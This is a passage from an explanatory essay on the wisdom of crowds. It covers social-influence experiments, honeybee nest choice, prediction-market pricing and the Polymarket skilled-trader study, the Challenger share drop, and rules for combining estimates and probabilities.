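The improvement from 0.70 to 0.62 is modest, but collecting more independent answers could hardly have achieved it. If 40 people with this much scatter had made uncorrelated errors with no shared bias, their mean would typically have been off by only about 0.15. Nearly all of the 0.70 was therefore error the members shared, and seeing others' answers removed a little of it. Becker (2018) argues in *The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds* that the Zurich experiment was too small to detect an effect of this size.

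Seeing others' answers can improve accuracy even on politically divisive questions. In *The Wisdom of Partisan Crowds* (2019), Becker, Ethan Porter and Centola put Democrats and Republicans into separate decentralised networks and asked factual questions on which the parties tend to disagree. Members saw only their own side's answers, yet both groups' answers became more accurate and moved closer together.

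### People who don't budge

If accurate people revise less, an observer could look for them by seeing who changes their answer least. Madirolas and de Polavieja (2015), in *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence*, tried this on the Zurich data. They measured how far each student moved towards the others' answers on a logarithmic scale. A student who guessed 200, saw 800 and changed to 400 had moved halfway, because 400 is double 200 and 800 is double 400. On average, the students moved 53% of the way, but some hardly moved and others adopted the group's answer almost completely.

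Madirolas and de Polavieja then discarded the students who had changed their answers the most and took the geometric mean of the remaining students' first answers. For the length of the Swiss-Italian border, which is 734 km, this gave 714 km, compared with 302 km for the whole crowd. Two variants of the method gave 689 and 780 km. A different technique, which looked for clusters of people who resisted changing their answers, gave between 422 and 512 km, which was better than the whole crowd's answer but still well short of the true length.

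The method needs neither a record of past performance nor the right answer. It may not work as well elsewhere, because the border question is a striking case and the number of resisters is small. The method also assumes that people resist because they know something, but some may just be obstinate.

Madirolas and de Polavieja also tried a simpler method, weighting the students by their stated confidence, but it did not improve the crowd's estimate. In *Social Influence and the Collective Dynamics of Opinion Formation* (2013), Moussaïd, Kämmer and colleagues found almost no correlation between confidence and accuracy when 52 people answered 32 general-knowledge questions. Only the top level of confidence, 6 on a six-point scale, was a useful sign of accuracy. At that level, 80% of answers were good or very good, while at level 5, 39% were bad or very bad. High confidence became even less informative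 after people had seen someone else's answer.

In the experiment by Becker and colleagues, a person's error on one question barely predicted their error on another. The people who held firm on a question seem to have had some sense that they knew the answer to that particular question.

### The shape of the first answers

Whether contact helps also depends on what people's answers are like before they see anyone else's. *Effects of Social Influence on the Wisdom of Crowds* (2012) argued from a model that the effect of social influence depends on how diverse and accurate the crowd is at the start, so it makes no sense to ask whether influence is good or bad for crowds overall. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022) combined this idea with the structure of the network in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*.

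In this model, the group's final answer combines the plain mean of the first answers with the first answer of one influential person, who could be anybody. The more weight that person has, the more centralised the group. If the first answers scatter evenly around the truth, giving one person extra weight only adds noise. If a few wild guesses have pulled the mean far from the truth, a person picked at random is probably closer than the mean, so giving that person extra weight will probably help.

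Almaatouq and colleagues tested the model on four earlier experiments, with 2,885 people in 99 groups and 54 estimation tasks. For each task, they checked whether the first answers better fitted a symmetrical bell curve or a lopsided curve with a long tail of high guesses. Most tasks had the long tail. On those tasks, the revised answers had smaller errors in more centralised groups, while on the bell-shaped tasks, decentralised groups had the smaller errors. They count any group that has interacted as somewhat centralised, because talkative or stubborn members gain influence even when everyone has the same number of links. *Network Structures of Collective Intelligence* (2020) applies the same reasoning to the choice between open discussion and an exchange of numbers.

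This largely reconciles the experiments. Contact can help more when the mean of the separate answers is badly off. Lorenz and colleagues judged their crowds by the geometric mean, which wild guesses barely affect, and that may be partly why they found so little improvement.

Giving one person extra influence can bring a group's answer closer to the truth most of the time without reducing its average error, so expecting wild guesses is not enough reason to appoint a leader. Suppose the truth is 100, nine people guess exactly that, and the tenth guesses 10,000. The mean is 1,090. If a randomly chosen person's guess gets a third of the weight and the mean gets the rest, the group's answer is 760 nine times out of ten and 4,060 otherwise. This centralised group usually does better than the plain mean, but its average miss is the same, 990, and its worst miss is far larger. Almaatouq and colleagues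 compare the two structures in their model by how often each comes closer to the truth, and they acknowledge that a different measure could favour a different structure. In this example, the median of the ten independent guesses is exactly right.

### Talking it over

In most of these experiments people saw only numbers, but in a conversation they can also give reasons. Joaquin Navajas and colleagues tested the effect of discussion in *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates outperforms the wisdom of large crowds* (2018). They asked a live audience of 5,180 people questions such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. People first answered alone, then tried to agree on an answer in groups of five. The average of four groups' answers was more accurate than the average of thousands of individual answers.

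Navajas and another team repeated the experiment online with 500 people, who chatted by text in groups of four. *Collective problem decomposition improves the wisdom of deliberative crowds* (Barrera-Lemarchand, Lescano-Charreau and colleagues, 2026) reports that the groups' agreed answers had an average error of 0.72 on a standardised scale, compared with 1.18 for the mean of the members' first answers. Eight group answers together were also more accurate than the average of 32 individual ones, so the benefit didn't come from consulting more people. It didn't come from a few dominant members either, since people contributed about equally whatever their accuracy or confidence.

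The researchers used the chat logs to see how groups reached agreement. Suppose four people think the Eiffel Tower is 100, 200, 500 and 800 metres tall. They could discard the extremes and average the other two guesses, which gives 350 metres. Or they could set aside their guesses and reason that the tower is about as tall as a building with 100 floors of 3.5 metres each. That also gives 350 metres, which is 26 metres too high. Breaking a problem into parts that are easier to estimate is called the Fermi method, after the physicist Enrico Fermi.

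Groups that relied more on the Fermi method had smaller errors, though the correlation was weak, at −0.20. These groups had been no more accurate than the others before the discussion. To find out whether the method caused the improvement, Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues told 30 groups to use it, by breaking the questions into parts, and another 30 to share their guesses and combine them however they liked. The Fermi groups did slightly better, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. The margin of error includes zero, although the test the researchers had chosen in advance found the difference just significant.

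In a further experiment, 80 people used the method in groups and 80 used it alone. Those who worked in groups ended up with more accurate individual answers. They also wrote things like "too much" and "too little" more often, which suggests that they were correcting each other's assumptions. Assumptions are hard to correct alone, and easier to correct when everyone can see the steps of an estimate.

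The evidence that talking in small groups helps is therefore stronger than the evidence for any one explanation of why it helps. On questions that attract wild guesses, a group can also beat a plain mean easily, because it can ignore a member who thinks the tower is 8,000 metres tall. But a group that works out a new answer can correct an error that all its members shared at the start, which no average of their first answers could do reliably.

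The groups in these experiments never heard each other's discussions, so a bad assumption in one group couldn't spread to the others. Averaging the groups' answers could therefore still cancel some of their errors. In a single discussion among all 500 people, a bad assumption could have spread to everyone.

### Whether a crowd needs independence

A combined answer can be accurate even when people's errors are correlated, if someone knows how the errors are related. *Wisdom of Crowds Effects under Antagonistic Interactions and Correlated Opinions* (Razaq and Altafini, 2025) shows mathematically that a group can reduce its error even when its members' first opinions are strongly correlated, although some members may then need negative weights.

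Suppose two forecasters have no bias and typical errors of 10 and 20, and their errors have a correlation of 0.8. Their plain average is typically off by 14.3, which is worse than the better forecaster alone. The best combination takes four-thirds of the better forecast and subtracts a third of the worse one, and its typical error is 8.9. This works because the two tend to err in the same direction, and the worse one errs by more. When the worse forecast is far above the better one, both are probably too high.

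Few people have the records to calculate such weights, but asking people separately is a simple precaution against copied errors. It matters most when people choose in sequence between two options or when everyone listens to the same person, because copying does the most damage in those cases. It doesn't correct mistakes that people make on their own, such as the Zurich students' low guesses. Independence is therefore one way to keep people from sharing the same errors, but a group can be accurate without it. Traders who watch a market price also give up causal independence, and their forecasts are often good.

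Starting with separate answers also lets a group see how discussion changes its judgement. A committee that writes down its estimates before anyone speaks can still discuss them afterwards, see who changes their mind, and compare the new average with the old one. If the chair speaks first, nobody can find out what the others would have said.

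## Decentralisation: local knowledge combined without a controller

Galton's entrants chose for themselves which parts of the ox to look at and how to interpret what they saw, which is all that decentralisation requires. But Galton combined their estimates centrally, borrowing all the cards and working out the median himself. Craven, too, did the combining himself when his team bet on where the *Scorpion* lay.

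Decentralised gathering helps by making people's errors less correlated. Combining must also be decentralised when nobody can collect everyone's knowledge in one place, because it changes too fast or the people who hold it could never write it all down. The crowd then needs a way to reach an answer without anyone in charge of calculating it.

### Hayek's argument about prices

The economist Friedrich Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, asked whether a central board could plan an economy. He granted that a board of experts might hold the best scientific knowledge, if the right ones could be chosen. But much useful knowledge concerns "the particular circumstances of time and place". A shipper knows which steamer is about to sail half empty, and an estate agent knows which house has just come free. Such knowledge soon goes out of date, and statistics can't convey it to a board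 because they lump together things that differ in location or quality. Hayek concluded that the people on the spot must make the decisions.

Those people also need to know what is happening elsewhere, and Hayek thought they could learn enough from prices. Suppose a tin mine closes, or someone finds a new use for tin. The few people who know about it compete for the available tin, and its price rises. A manufacturer who sees only the higher price uses less tin or switches to a substitute, whose price then rises too. Thousands of people save tin without knowing why it is scarce.

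Hayek thought that goods keep flowing because people constantly adjust, with one supplier stepping in when another fails to deliver. This differs from averaging, and he explicitly rejected the idea that economies are stable because random changes cancel out. Unlike the guesses Galton compared with the ox's weight, the price of tin can't be checked later against a true value. Hayek's argument therefore shows how a price can coordinate people who know different things, but not that the price is a good forecast. For a price to forecast well, traders need something to trade whose value depends on a fact they will eventually learn.

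### How a swarm chooses a nest

Honeybees combine local knowledge without prices. In late spring or early summer, the queen leaves a crowded hive with about half of the workers. The swarm clusters on a branch while several hundred scouts look for a new home, usually a hollow tree. American Scientist's *Group Decision Making in Honey Bee Swarms* (2006) describes how the biologist Thomas Seeley and his colleagues worked out how the swarm chooses one. They ran many of their experiments on Appledore Island, off the coast of Maine, which has so few trees that the scouts had to consider the researchers' nest boxes.

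A scout that finds a good hole returns to the swarm and performs a waggle dance, a repeated circuit whose angle and length indicate the direction and distance of the site. Scouts that follow the dance inspect the site themselves and dance for it only if they also like it. Seeley and Buhrman (2001) filmed scouts dancing for two boxes that differed only in size. Bees prefer a roomy nest, and the scouts averaged about 36 waggle runs per dance for the 40-litre box and 14 for the 15-litre one.

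Each time a scout revisits her site, she dances about 15 fewer circuits on her return. This widens the gap in dancing between good and mediocre sites. A scout who starts with 90 circuits performs 90 + 75 + 60 + 45 + 30 + 15 = 315 in total, while one who starts with 30 performs only 30 + 15 = 45, so a threefold difference becomes sevenfold. Every scout also eventually stops dancing, so a poor site loses its supporters without any of them having to change their minds.

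Scouts also stop scouts from rival sites from dancing. Seeley et al. (2011) gave swarms two identical boxes and marked the scouts at one box pink and those at the other yellow. Scouts butted dancing bees with their heads while buzzing briefly, which is known as a stop signal, and a dancer that received enough of these signals stopped dancing. While the swarms were still choosing, dancers received 213 stop signals from scouts of the other colour and 24 from scouts of their own. In the paper's mathematical model, a swarm without stop signals gets stuck between two equally good sites. With enough signals, the swarm settles on one of the two by chance, and if one site is sufficiently better, the swarm should choose it.

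The bees also have to know when to stop deliberating. In *Choosing a home*, Seeley and Visscher (2003) compared two explanations, that scouts notice when all the dances are for one site or that they notice when enough scouts are at one site. The second, called quorum sensing, fits the evidence better. Swarms choosing between two excellent boxes regularly took off while scouts were still dancing strongly for both. They began preparing to fly once about 15 scouts were at one box together. When the researchers put five boxes side by side, which spread the visiting scouts among them, swarms took 442 minutes on average to leave, compared with 196 minutes with a single box.

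A low quorum allows a quick decision but lets a few mistaken scouts make it. In a simulation described in American Scientist, a quorum of 15 to 20 bees gave a good balance between speed and accuracy. This is close to the 10 to 20 seen in real swarms.

Seeley and Buhrman tested whether this process leads to good choices by offering five swarms, one at a time, four 15-litre boxes and one 40-litre box. Four of the swarms chose the large box, which would happen less than 1% of the time if they chose at random. Scouts always found a small box first, sometimes about four hours earlier. In the failed trial, the scouts that visited the large box hardly danced, and nobody knows why. The result is still impressive for insects that mostly see one site at a time, although the sample was small and the researchers ranked the boxes by bees' preferences rather than by colony survival.

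### What the dances add to separate inspection

The swarm succeeds even though its scouts constantly influence each other, which might seem to contradict the case for independence. In *Independence and interdependence in collective decision making*, List, Elsholtz and Seeley (2009) used a simulation to separate a dance's influence on where a scout looks from its influence on what she concludes when she gets there.

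Their swarm had 200 scouts and five sites with qualities of 3, 5, 7, 9 and 10. The chance that an idle scout next danced for a given site was

(1 − λ) × chance of finding it unaided + λ × share of scouts dancing for it

The weight λ measures how much dances influence which site a scout finds. If a scout has a 5% chance of finding a site unaided, 40% of scouts are dancing for it and λ is 0.8, her chance of finding it is (0.2 × 5%) + (0.8 × 40%) = 33%. How long she then dances depends on her own assessment of the site, which can be accurate or very noisy.

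The table shows how often the best site won in 250 runs. To win, a site needed more than twice as many dancers as any other, with over a fifth of all scouts dancing.

| Weight on dances (λ) | Accurate scouts | Noisy scouts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 98% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 42% | 38% |
| 0.2 | 4% | 3% |

In nearly all the other runs, no site won. Even with λ at 0.2, the best site had the most dancers in at least 70% of runs, so the swarm mainly lacked agreement. List and colleagues then let scouts copy dances without judging the sites. In one such run, growing support for the second-worst site attracted still more support, as in an information cascade.

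If 40 accurate scouts inspected each site and a beekeeper could average their assessments, he would pick the best site about 99% of the time and would hardly need the scouts' dances. A swarm has no such controller, so the scouts have to influence each other to agree. This influence does little harm because each scout still checks the site for herself.

Scouts have no reason to mislead each other, since they will all live in the same nest. People often do have a reason, and a prediction market deals with this by making them bet on their judgements.

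### How a bet moves a price

A simple prediction-market contract pays $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. If the contract costs 50 cents and a trader thinks the event is 70% likely, she expects to make 20 cents on each one she buys. Her buying pushes the price up. She doesn't have to explain what she knows, and nobody has to decide whether she is an expert. Other traders see only that the price has risen, as Hayek's manufacturer does when he looks at the price of tin.

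On an ordinary exchange, each buyer needs a seller and may not find one if few people are trading. Chen and Pennock point out in *A Utility Framework for Bounded-Loss Market Makers* that posting an offer in such a market reveals information with little chance of a reward. More fundamentally, if everyone trades only to profit from better information, each trader should wonder what the other side knows and may sensibly decide not to trade, so informed traders need someone who is willing to lose.

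A sponsor can pay for a forecast by covering the losses of an automated market maker, a program that always offers to buy and sell. The economist Robin Hanson (2007), in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*, treats the current price as the latest forecast, which anyone can replace with their own. Once the outcome is known, they receive the score their forecast earned minus the score of the forecast they replaced, so they profit if theirs was better and lose if it was worse. The scores of the forecasts in between cancel out, so the sponsor pays only the difference between the last forecast's score and the first's, however many people trade.

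The same rule can be written in terms of shares. If traders hold Y "yes" shares and N "no" shares, the total they have paid, up to a constant, is

C = b × ln(e^(Y/b) + e^(N/b))

and the price of a "yes" share is

e^(Y/b) / (e^(Y/b) + e^(N/b))

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and the sponsor chooses b, which controls how many shares it takes to move the price.

Let b be 100. Before anyone trades, C is 100 × ln 2 = 69.31 and the price is 0.50. Ada buys 50 "yes" shares. C rises to 100 × ln(e^0.5 + 1) = 97.41, so she pays the difference, $28.10, or about 56 cents a share. The price is now 1.649/2.649 = 0.62. If she thinks the event is 62% likely, she stops here, because another share would cost as much as she thinks it is worth.

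Bo thinks the event is only 40% likely, so he buys "no" shares until the "yes" price falls to 0.40. He needs about 91 of them, at a cost of $44.20. The three parties then stand to gain or lose the following amounts:

| | Event happens | Event does not happen |
|---|---|---|
| Ada (moved the price from 0.50 to 0.62) | +$21.90 | −$28.10 |
| Bo (moved it from 0.62 to 0.40) | −$44.20 | +$46.30 |
| Market maker | +$22.30 | −$18.20 |

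If the event doesn't happen, Bo wins because he moved the price in the right direction. The sponsor loses $18.20 and gets a final forecast of 40%, which is closer to the outcome than the 50% it started with. With two outcomes and a starting price of 0.50, the sponsor can lose at most b × ln 2, or $69.31 here. A larger b would let people trade more without moving the price much, but it would raise the maximum loss. With b at 1,000, Ada's 50 shares would have moved the price only to 0.51, and the sponsor could have lost up to $693.

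A prediction market still needs someone to write the question, run the market and rule on the outcome, but that person doesn't decide whose opinion counts. People who stake more money have more influence on the price, and those who keep losing eventually have less to stake.

### Whether a price is an average belief

The economist Charles Manski argued in 2004 that a price of 0.60 needn't mean that traders believe, on average, that an event is 60% likely, although people commonly read it that way. His argument assumes that traders are risk-neutral, meaning they care only about expected profit.

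Suppose 100 such traders have $1 each. Sixty think the event is 65% likely and forty think it is 10% likely, so their average belief is 43%. Each stakes the whole dollar on whichever side looks profitable. At a price of 0.60, the sixty optimists buy 60/0.60 = 100 "yes" shares, and the forty pessimists buy 40/0.40 = 100 "no" shares. The two sides match, so the price settles at 0.60, far above the average belief.

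In this market the price equals the share of traders who think it is too low. It doesn't depend on how strongly traders disagree with it, so a price of 0.60 is consistent with any average belief between 0.36 and 0.84.

Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006) replied in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities* by describing conditions under which the price does equal the average belief. In one case, traders have equal wealth and dislike risk in such a way that doubling their money is worth the same to them whether they are rich or poor. They then buy shares in proportion to the gap between their belief and the price. In the example, the price would be 0.43. Each of the sixty optimists is 0.22 above that price and each of the forty pessimists is 0.33 below it, so the two groups' purchases balance (60 × 0.22 = 40 × 0.33).

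Wolfers and Zitzewitz found that prices are usually close to the average belief in a broad class of models. *Risk Aversion, Beliefs, and Prediction Market Equilibrium* also finds that attitudes to risk and the spread of beliefs have a large effect on the price. Manski's case therefore looks extreme, since few people stake everything they have on a small advantage. But the reply to Manski also assumes that optimists are not much richer than pessimists. If they were, the price would be closer to the optimists' belief.

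Marginal Revolution's *More on what Prediction Markets Mean* (2004) gave Manski a shorter answer. It argued that the price doesn't need to be an average as long as it predicts events well, and that Manski hadn't offered a better way to combine people's information. This seems right as a defence of using the price. It is less helpful to anyone who cites accurate markets as evidence for the wisdom of crowds, because a price that isn't an average may be accurate for reasons other than errors cancelling out.

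### The informed few on Polymarket

In a paper from April 2026, Roberto Gómez-Cram, Yunhan Guo, Theis Jensen and Howard Kung argue that this is what happens. They studied trading from 2023 to 2025 on Polymarket, one of the largest prediction markets. The Jerusalem Post reports that their data covered 1.72 million accounts, 98,906 events and $13.76 billion in trades. Gómez-Cram and his co-authors accept that such markets can be accurate, but ask who makes them so. He writes in City AM's *How are prediction markets like Polymarket more accurate than Wall Street analysts?* that, a day before companies announced their earnings, prediction markets were right about 78% of outcomes and analysts about 62%.

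Profit alone isn't enough to identify skilled traders, because with so many accounts, thousands will make money by luck. The four economists therefore compared each account's record with many random versions of it, which kept the same trades but in effect tossed a coin to decide whether each was a purchase or a sale. If the real record does better than nearly all of the random ones, luck is an unlikely explanation.

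In *Wisdom of a Few?*, LeCompte reports that about 3.1% of accounts counted as skilled. Together with market makers, who were 0.1% of accounts, they earned more than 30% of the profits. Large winnings were a poor guide to skill, since only 12% of the most profitable accounts counted as skilled, according to ForkLog's *Researchers Question the 'Wisdom of Crowds' on Polymarket*. The skilled traders tended to react to news first, and their trades regularly moved prices towards the right outcome. Most other traders lost money. Gómez-Cram and his co-authors conclude that an informed minority makes the prices accurate at the majority's expense.

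There is good evidence that some traders are skilled. Of those who passed the test, 44% also passed on later data, far more than would by luck alone. It is harder to show that the rest know nothing. Someone who wins 55% of even-money bets on average has only about a 6% chance of winning at least 15 out of 20, the number needed to do better than about 98% of coin-tossers. Most people in a slightly informed crowd would therefore fail such a test, even if their combined knowledge were considerable. The other traders' losses don't prove that they are ignorant either, since a trader can know something and still know less than the price already reflects. The finding that skilled traders move prices in the right direction is therefore stronger evidence against the crowd than the low number of skilled accounts.

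A defender of crowds can also reply that the informed minority wouldn't trade without the majority, because, as Chen and Pennock explain, people with good information need someone to bet against. On Hanson's market a sponsor pays for the forecast. On Polymarket the losing traders largely pay for it, and readers get it free. Asterisk's *Are Prediction Markets Good for Anything?* quotes Vitalik Buterin, who created the cryptocurrency Ethereum, describing Polymarket as a betting site for those who bet and a news site for those who only read the charts.

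Nobody could have named the skilled 3% in advance. A list of the biggest winners would have consisted mostly of lucky traders. Even the researchers' test, which needed a long record of trades, was unreliable, since more than half of those who passed it did not pass it again. In an open market skilled traders select themselves, whereas anyone averaging the forecasts of a select crowd has to identify the best forecasters first.

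Both sides can therefore be right. The study is strong evidence against the idea that Polymarket's prices are accurate because a million people's errors cancel out. But it doesn't show that the skilled traders would produce the same forecasts on their own, because they would then have only each other to win money from.

### Insiders and manipulators

TodayOnChain's *Only 3% of traders drive Polymarket's accuracy, not the crowd, study finds* mentions that skilled traders may have used information that wasn't public. The test can't distinguish a careful analyst from an official who keeps betting on his own department's decisions. It would also miss an insider who trades only once, because a single correct bet could easily be luck.

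In Hanson's market with b at 100, an insider who knows that the event will happen can spend about $230 to push the price from 0.50 to 0.95, and he will make $64. One person has then made the forecast excellent, which benefits anyone who only reads the price. But the other traders lose more often, and if they leave, there is less money to attract people who might have worked out the answer from public evidence.

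Insiders can also influence the outcomes they bet on. An employee who can delay a product's launch could buy shares that pay out if the launch is late, and then delay it. The market's forecast would look accurate, but the market would have helped cause the delay.

A manipulator wants to move the price regardless of the truth, perhaps to make a candidate look popular. Suppose an event has a true chance of 50%, and he buys 50 "yes" shares, as Ada did, to push the price to 0.62. He is equally likely to win $21.90 or lose $28.10, so he expects to lose about $3.10. Anyone who knows the true chance can push the price back to 0.50 and expect to gain the same $3.10. If he tries again, they can expect to gain another $3.10. Like other losing traders, a manipulator therefore gives informed people a financial reason to take part.

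This defence works only if somebody is confident enough to bet against the manipulator. A sudden price jump looks the same whether a manipulator or an insider caused it. If insiders are common, a sensible trader may assume that the buyer knows something and not bet against the false price. Insider trading can therefore make manipulation easier in the market as a whole, even if it makes a particular forecast more accurate.

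*The Wisdom of the Crowds* (Lux and Sapozhnikov, 2026) puts trading on prediction markets at nearly $64 billion in 2025 and on pace to reach $325 billion in 2026. Moving the price costs more in a busy market, but secret information is also worth more there.

### The Challenger shares

Surowiecki's best-known example of an accurate market comes from ordinary share trading. The space shuttle Challenger exploded shortly before noon, New York time, on 28 January 1986. Within minutes, investors were selling shares in the shuttle's four main contractors. Rockwell had built the shuttle and its main engines, Lockheed managed ground support, Martin Marietta made the external fuel tank and Morton Thiokol made the solid-fuel boosters.

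The economists Michael Maloney and Harold Mulherin later reconstructed the day's trading. So many people tried to sell Thiokol that the stock exchange briefly halted trading in it. By the close, its shares had fallen about 12%, and the other three companies' shares had fallen about 2% to 3%. Nobody had publicly established the cause at that point. In June a presidential commission blamed a failed seal in one of Thiokol's boosters.

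Maloney and Mulherin looked for evidence that Thiokol's insiders had sold their shares that day and found none. Surowiecki takes this as a sign that the market had pooled scattered knowledge. He may be right, but Thiokol's engineers had warned about the seals in cold weather the night before the launch, so some people already had a very good idea of what might have gone wrong. A few well-informed traders could still have led the selling.

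Investors may not have identified a culprit at all. A share price falls by the loss investors expect, which depends on both how likely the company is to be at fault and how much blame would hurt it. Suppose each of four contractors has a 25% chance of being to blame. If blame would cost one of them 48% of its value and the others 10% each, the first company's shares should fall by 12% and the others' by 2.5%. Those falls are very similar to the actual ones on the day, even though investors in this example have no idea who is at fault.

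Even without that problem, one success is weak evidence. If the company whose shares fell furthest were a random choice from the four, it would be the guilty one a quarter of the time, so even a market that always found the culprit would make this result only four times as likely as chance would. People also retell the story because the market picked the right company. To test whether share prices can identify culprits, someone would have to list accidents with several suspects before checking the share prices, then count how often the company whose shares fell furthest was to blame.

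## Aggregation: how the combining rule changes the answer

On a prediction market, trading turns people's judgements into one number. Anyone who collects separate answers has to choose a rule for combining them, and when the guesses are skewed, that choice can matter more than the size of the crowd.

Suppose nine people guess how many beads are in a jar that holds 1,000. Eight of them guess 300, 400, 500, 600, 800, 1,000, 1,500 and 2,400. The table shows the results of four combining rules for each of three possible ninth guesses. The trimmed mean leaves out the highest and lowest guesses and averages the rest. The geometric mean is the ninth root of the product of the nine guesses.

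| Rule | Ninth guess is 4,000 | Ninth guess is 20,000 | Ninth guess is 2,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1,278 | 3,056 | 223,056 |
| Median | 800 | 800 | 800 |
| Trimmed mean | 1,029 | 1,029 | 1,029 |
| Geometric mean | 907 | 1,084 | 1,809 |

One wild guess can push the mean up without limit. The geometric mean rises much more slowly. With nine guesses, making one of them 100 times larger multiplies it by only the ninth root of 100, about 1.67, but a single guess of zero would make it zero. The trimmed mean protects only against as many wild guesses as it leaves out. If a second person had guessed 20,000 instead of 2,400, the trimmed mean would have been 3,543. The median would still have been 800, which is 20% too low.

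The penalty for errors matters too. *Rescuing Collective Wisdom when the Average Group Opinion Is Wrong* gives the standard result for someone who knows how likely each possible value is. The best answer is the median of that probability distribution if the penalty is proportional to the error, and the mean if the penalty grows with the square of the error. But a crowd's guesses may be a poor guide to how likely each value is, so this result doesn't determine how to combine them.

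### Scales and majorities

Some judgements can't be averaged. *Collective intelligence through aggregation* (Dietrich and List, 2026) gives the examples of exam grades (A, B, C) and verbal probabilities ("likely", "unlikely"). The median needs only an order from lowest to highest, so it works for both.

Even with numbers, the average can depend on an arbitrary choice of scale. Averaging temperatures in Celsius and then converting to Fahrenheit gives the same result as converting first, but the order matters for earthquake magnitudes and energies. If two experts put an earthquake at magnitudes 5 and 7, their average is 6. But each step in magnitude means about 32 times as much energy, so averaging the two energies and converting back gives a magnitude of about 6.8. The median of an odd number of estimates avoids this problem, because it is the same expert's estimate on either scale.

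The geometric mean is the ordinary mean taken on a logarithmic scale, so the choice between the two depends on whether people's errors look more like differences (100 too many) or ratios (twice the true number).

Dietrich and List, like Galton, favour the median partly because a majority would reject any other figure. They add that the median gives people less reason to lie. Suppose three committee members think a project will cost 10, 20 and 60 million pounds. The mean is 30 million, and the third member can raise it to 60 million by claiming to expect a cost of 150 million. That claim would leave the median at 20 million.

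The median can still be inaccurate, because a majority can err in the same direction. Dietrich and List mention one remedy, using a different percentile if the size of the bias is known.

### Why guesses of large numbers are lopsided

People tend to misjudge large quantities by a factor rather than by a fixed amount. Someone might estimate the beads in a jar by multiplying the number of layers by the number of beads in each, which also multiplies the errors in the two figures. Errors that multiply will add on a logarithmic scale, and the sum of many separate errors tends to follow a bell curve. Statisticians call guesses lognormal if their logarithms follow a bell curve. On an ordinary scale, such guesses bunch at the low end and have a long tail of high ones.

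*Counteracting estimation bias and social influence to improve the wisdom of crowds* (Kao, Berdahl and colleagues, 2018) links this shape to the Weber–Fechner law, an old finding about how perception relates to physical size. Moussaïd and colleagues tested the answers to 32 general-knowledge questions for this shape and couldn't reject it for 84% of the questions. But with only 52 people answering, the test could easily have missed modest departures from it.

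If the logarithms have a mean of m and a standard deviation of s, then

median = geometric mean = e^m

mean = e^(m + s²/2)

If guesses are lognormal and s is the standard deviation of their natural logarithms, the mean is 13% above the median when s is 0.5, 65% above it when s is 1, and about three times as high when s is 1.5. If people are as likely to guess half the true value as double it, the median and the geometric mean approach the true value as the crowd grows, but the mean stays too high. The median of about 157 guesses is only as precise as the geometric mean of 100.

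### Correcting a known bias

In practice, the typical guess is often too low. Kao and colleagues showed 812 people one jar each, containing between 54 and 27,852 objects, and offered a prize for the closest estimate. The guesses were roughly lognormal for every jar, and both m and s rose steadily with the logarithm of the true number, J:

m = 0.87 × ln J + 0.68

s = 0.16 × ln J − 0.30

For their three fullest jars, these lines imply roughly the following results:

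| Objects in the jar | Median guess | Mean guess |
|---|---|---|
| 659 | 560 | 730 |
| 5,897 | 3,800 | 6,800 |
| 27,852 | 14,500 | 35,600 |

In the actual data, the median was too low for four of the five jars, the mean was too high for four, and neither was consistently more accurate. Using a fixed percentile of the guesses wouldn't have solved the problem, because on the fitted lines the true number lies at about the 59th percentile for the jar of 659 objects and the 69th for the jar of 27,852.

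Kao and colleagues instead ran the first line backwards. If a new crowd's median is 2,000, the number of objects that would normally produce it is

J = e^((ln 2,000 − 0.68) / 0.87) ≈ 2,850

They corrected the mean in a similar way. A third method finds the number of objects that would make the full set of guesses most likely. In simulations, each of the three methods was more accurate than each of five standard rules 58% to 78% of the time. The advantage was smaller when they drew the guesses from their real data, and the corrected mean then beat only three of the five rules.

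The correction needs training data, and about 200 real guesses were enough for all three methods to outperform the standard rules. It also helps to know whether people have seen each other's answers. When Kao and colleagues simulated ten rounds of mutual influence, the third method, which had been the best, became very inaccurate for large numbers, while the corrected mean stayed accurate.

They also looked for hidden experts, as Madirolas and de Polavieja had done in the Zurich data. Of 602 people who saw what they took to be an average of others' guesses, 231 kept their own guess, but they were no more accurate than the rest. In this task, knowing how people generally go wrong was more useful than trying to find those who wouldn't change their guesses.

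The lines above apply to objects in jars, and other subjects need their own measurements. *Rescuing Collective Wisdom* describes how Whalen and Yeung measured a crowd's bias for films. The crowd underestimated every film's revenue, apparently by more for the bigger hits. Raising the estimates to correct for this made them considerably more accurate for films not used to measure the bias.

### Two forecasts of 70%

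Averaging probabilities raises a problem that averaging guesses about beads doesn't, because a probability already allows for what the forecaster doesn't know. Suppose two forecasters both think an event is 50% likely, then each finds evidence and raises the estimate to 70%. Their average is 70%, but whether that is right depends on what they found.

The calculation is easiest in odds, the probability that the event happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. Each forecaster's odds went from 1 to 1 to 7 to 3, so the evidence multiplied them by 7/3. If the two found independent evidence, someone who had all of it would multiply twice:

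1 × 7/3 × 7/3 = 49/9, or about 5.4 to 1

That is a probability of about 84%. If they had both read the same report, the second estimate would add no new evidence, and the right answer would be 70%. If each had relied on two equally strong clues, one of which they shared, there would be three clues in total, and the right answer would be 78%.

Extremising means pushing an average further from the starting point, here 50%, to allow for evidence that the forecasters don't share. Any average of 70% and 70% is 70%, so averaging alone can't do this.

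### Averaging odds instead of probabilities

The kind of average matters when forecasts differ. For forecasts of 70% and 90%, the arithmetic mean is 80%. The geometric mean of their odds, 7/3 and 9, is √21, or about 4.58 to 1, which is a probability of about 82%.

The gap can be much larger near 0% or 100%. Suppose an outsider gives an event a 20% chance and an insider gives it one in 1,000. The arithmetic mean is about 10%, and it would hardly change if the insider had said one in 100,000. The geometric mean of the odds would fall from 1.6% to 0.16%. This sensitivity improves the estimate if the insider knows something, but makes it worse if she chose such a small number carelessly.

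Averaging odds geometrically also treats new evidence consistently. Suppose two forecasters give 70% and 90%, and a report then doubles each one's odds. The geometric mean gives the same pooled forecast whether they update before pooling or after. The arithmetic mean of their probabilities gives 88.5% if they update before pooling and 88.9% if they update after.

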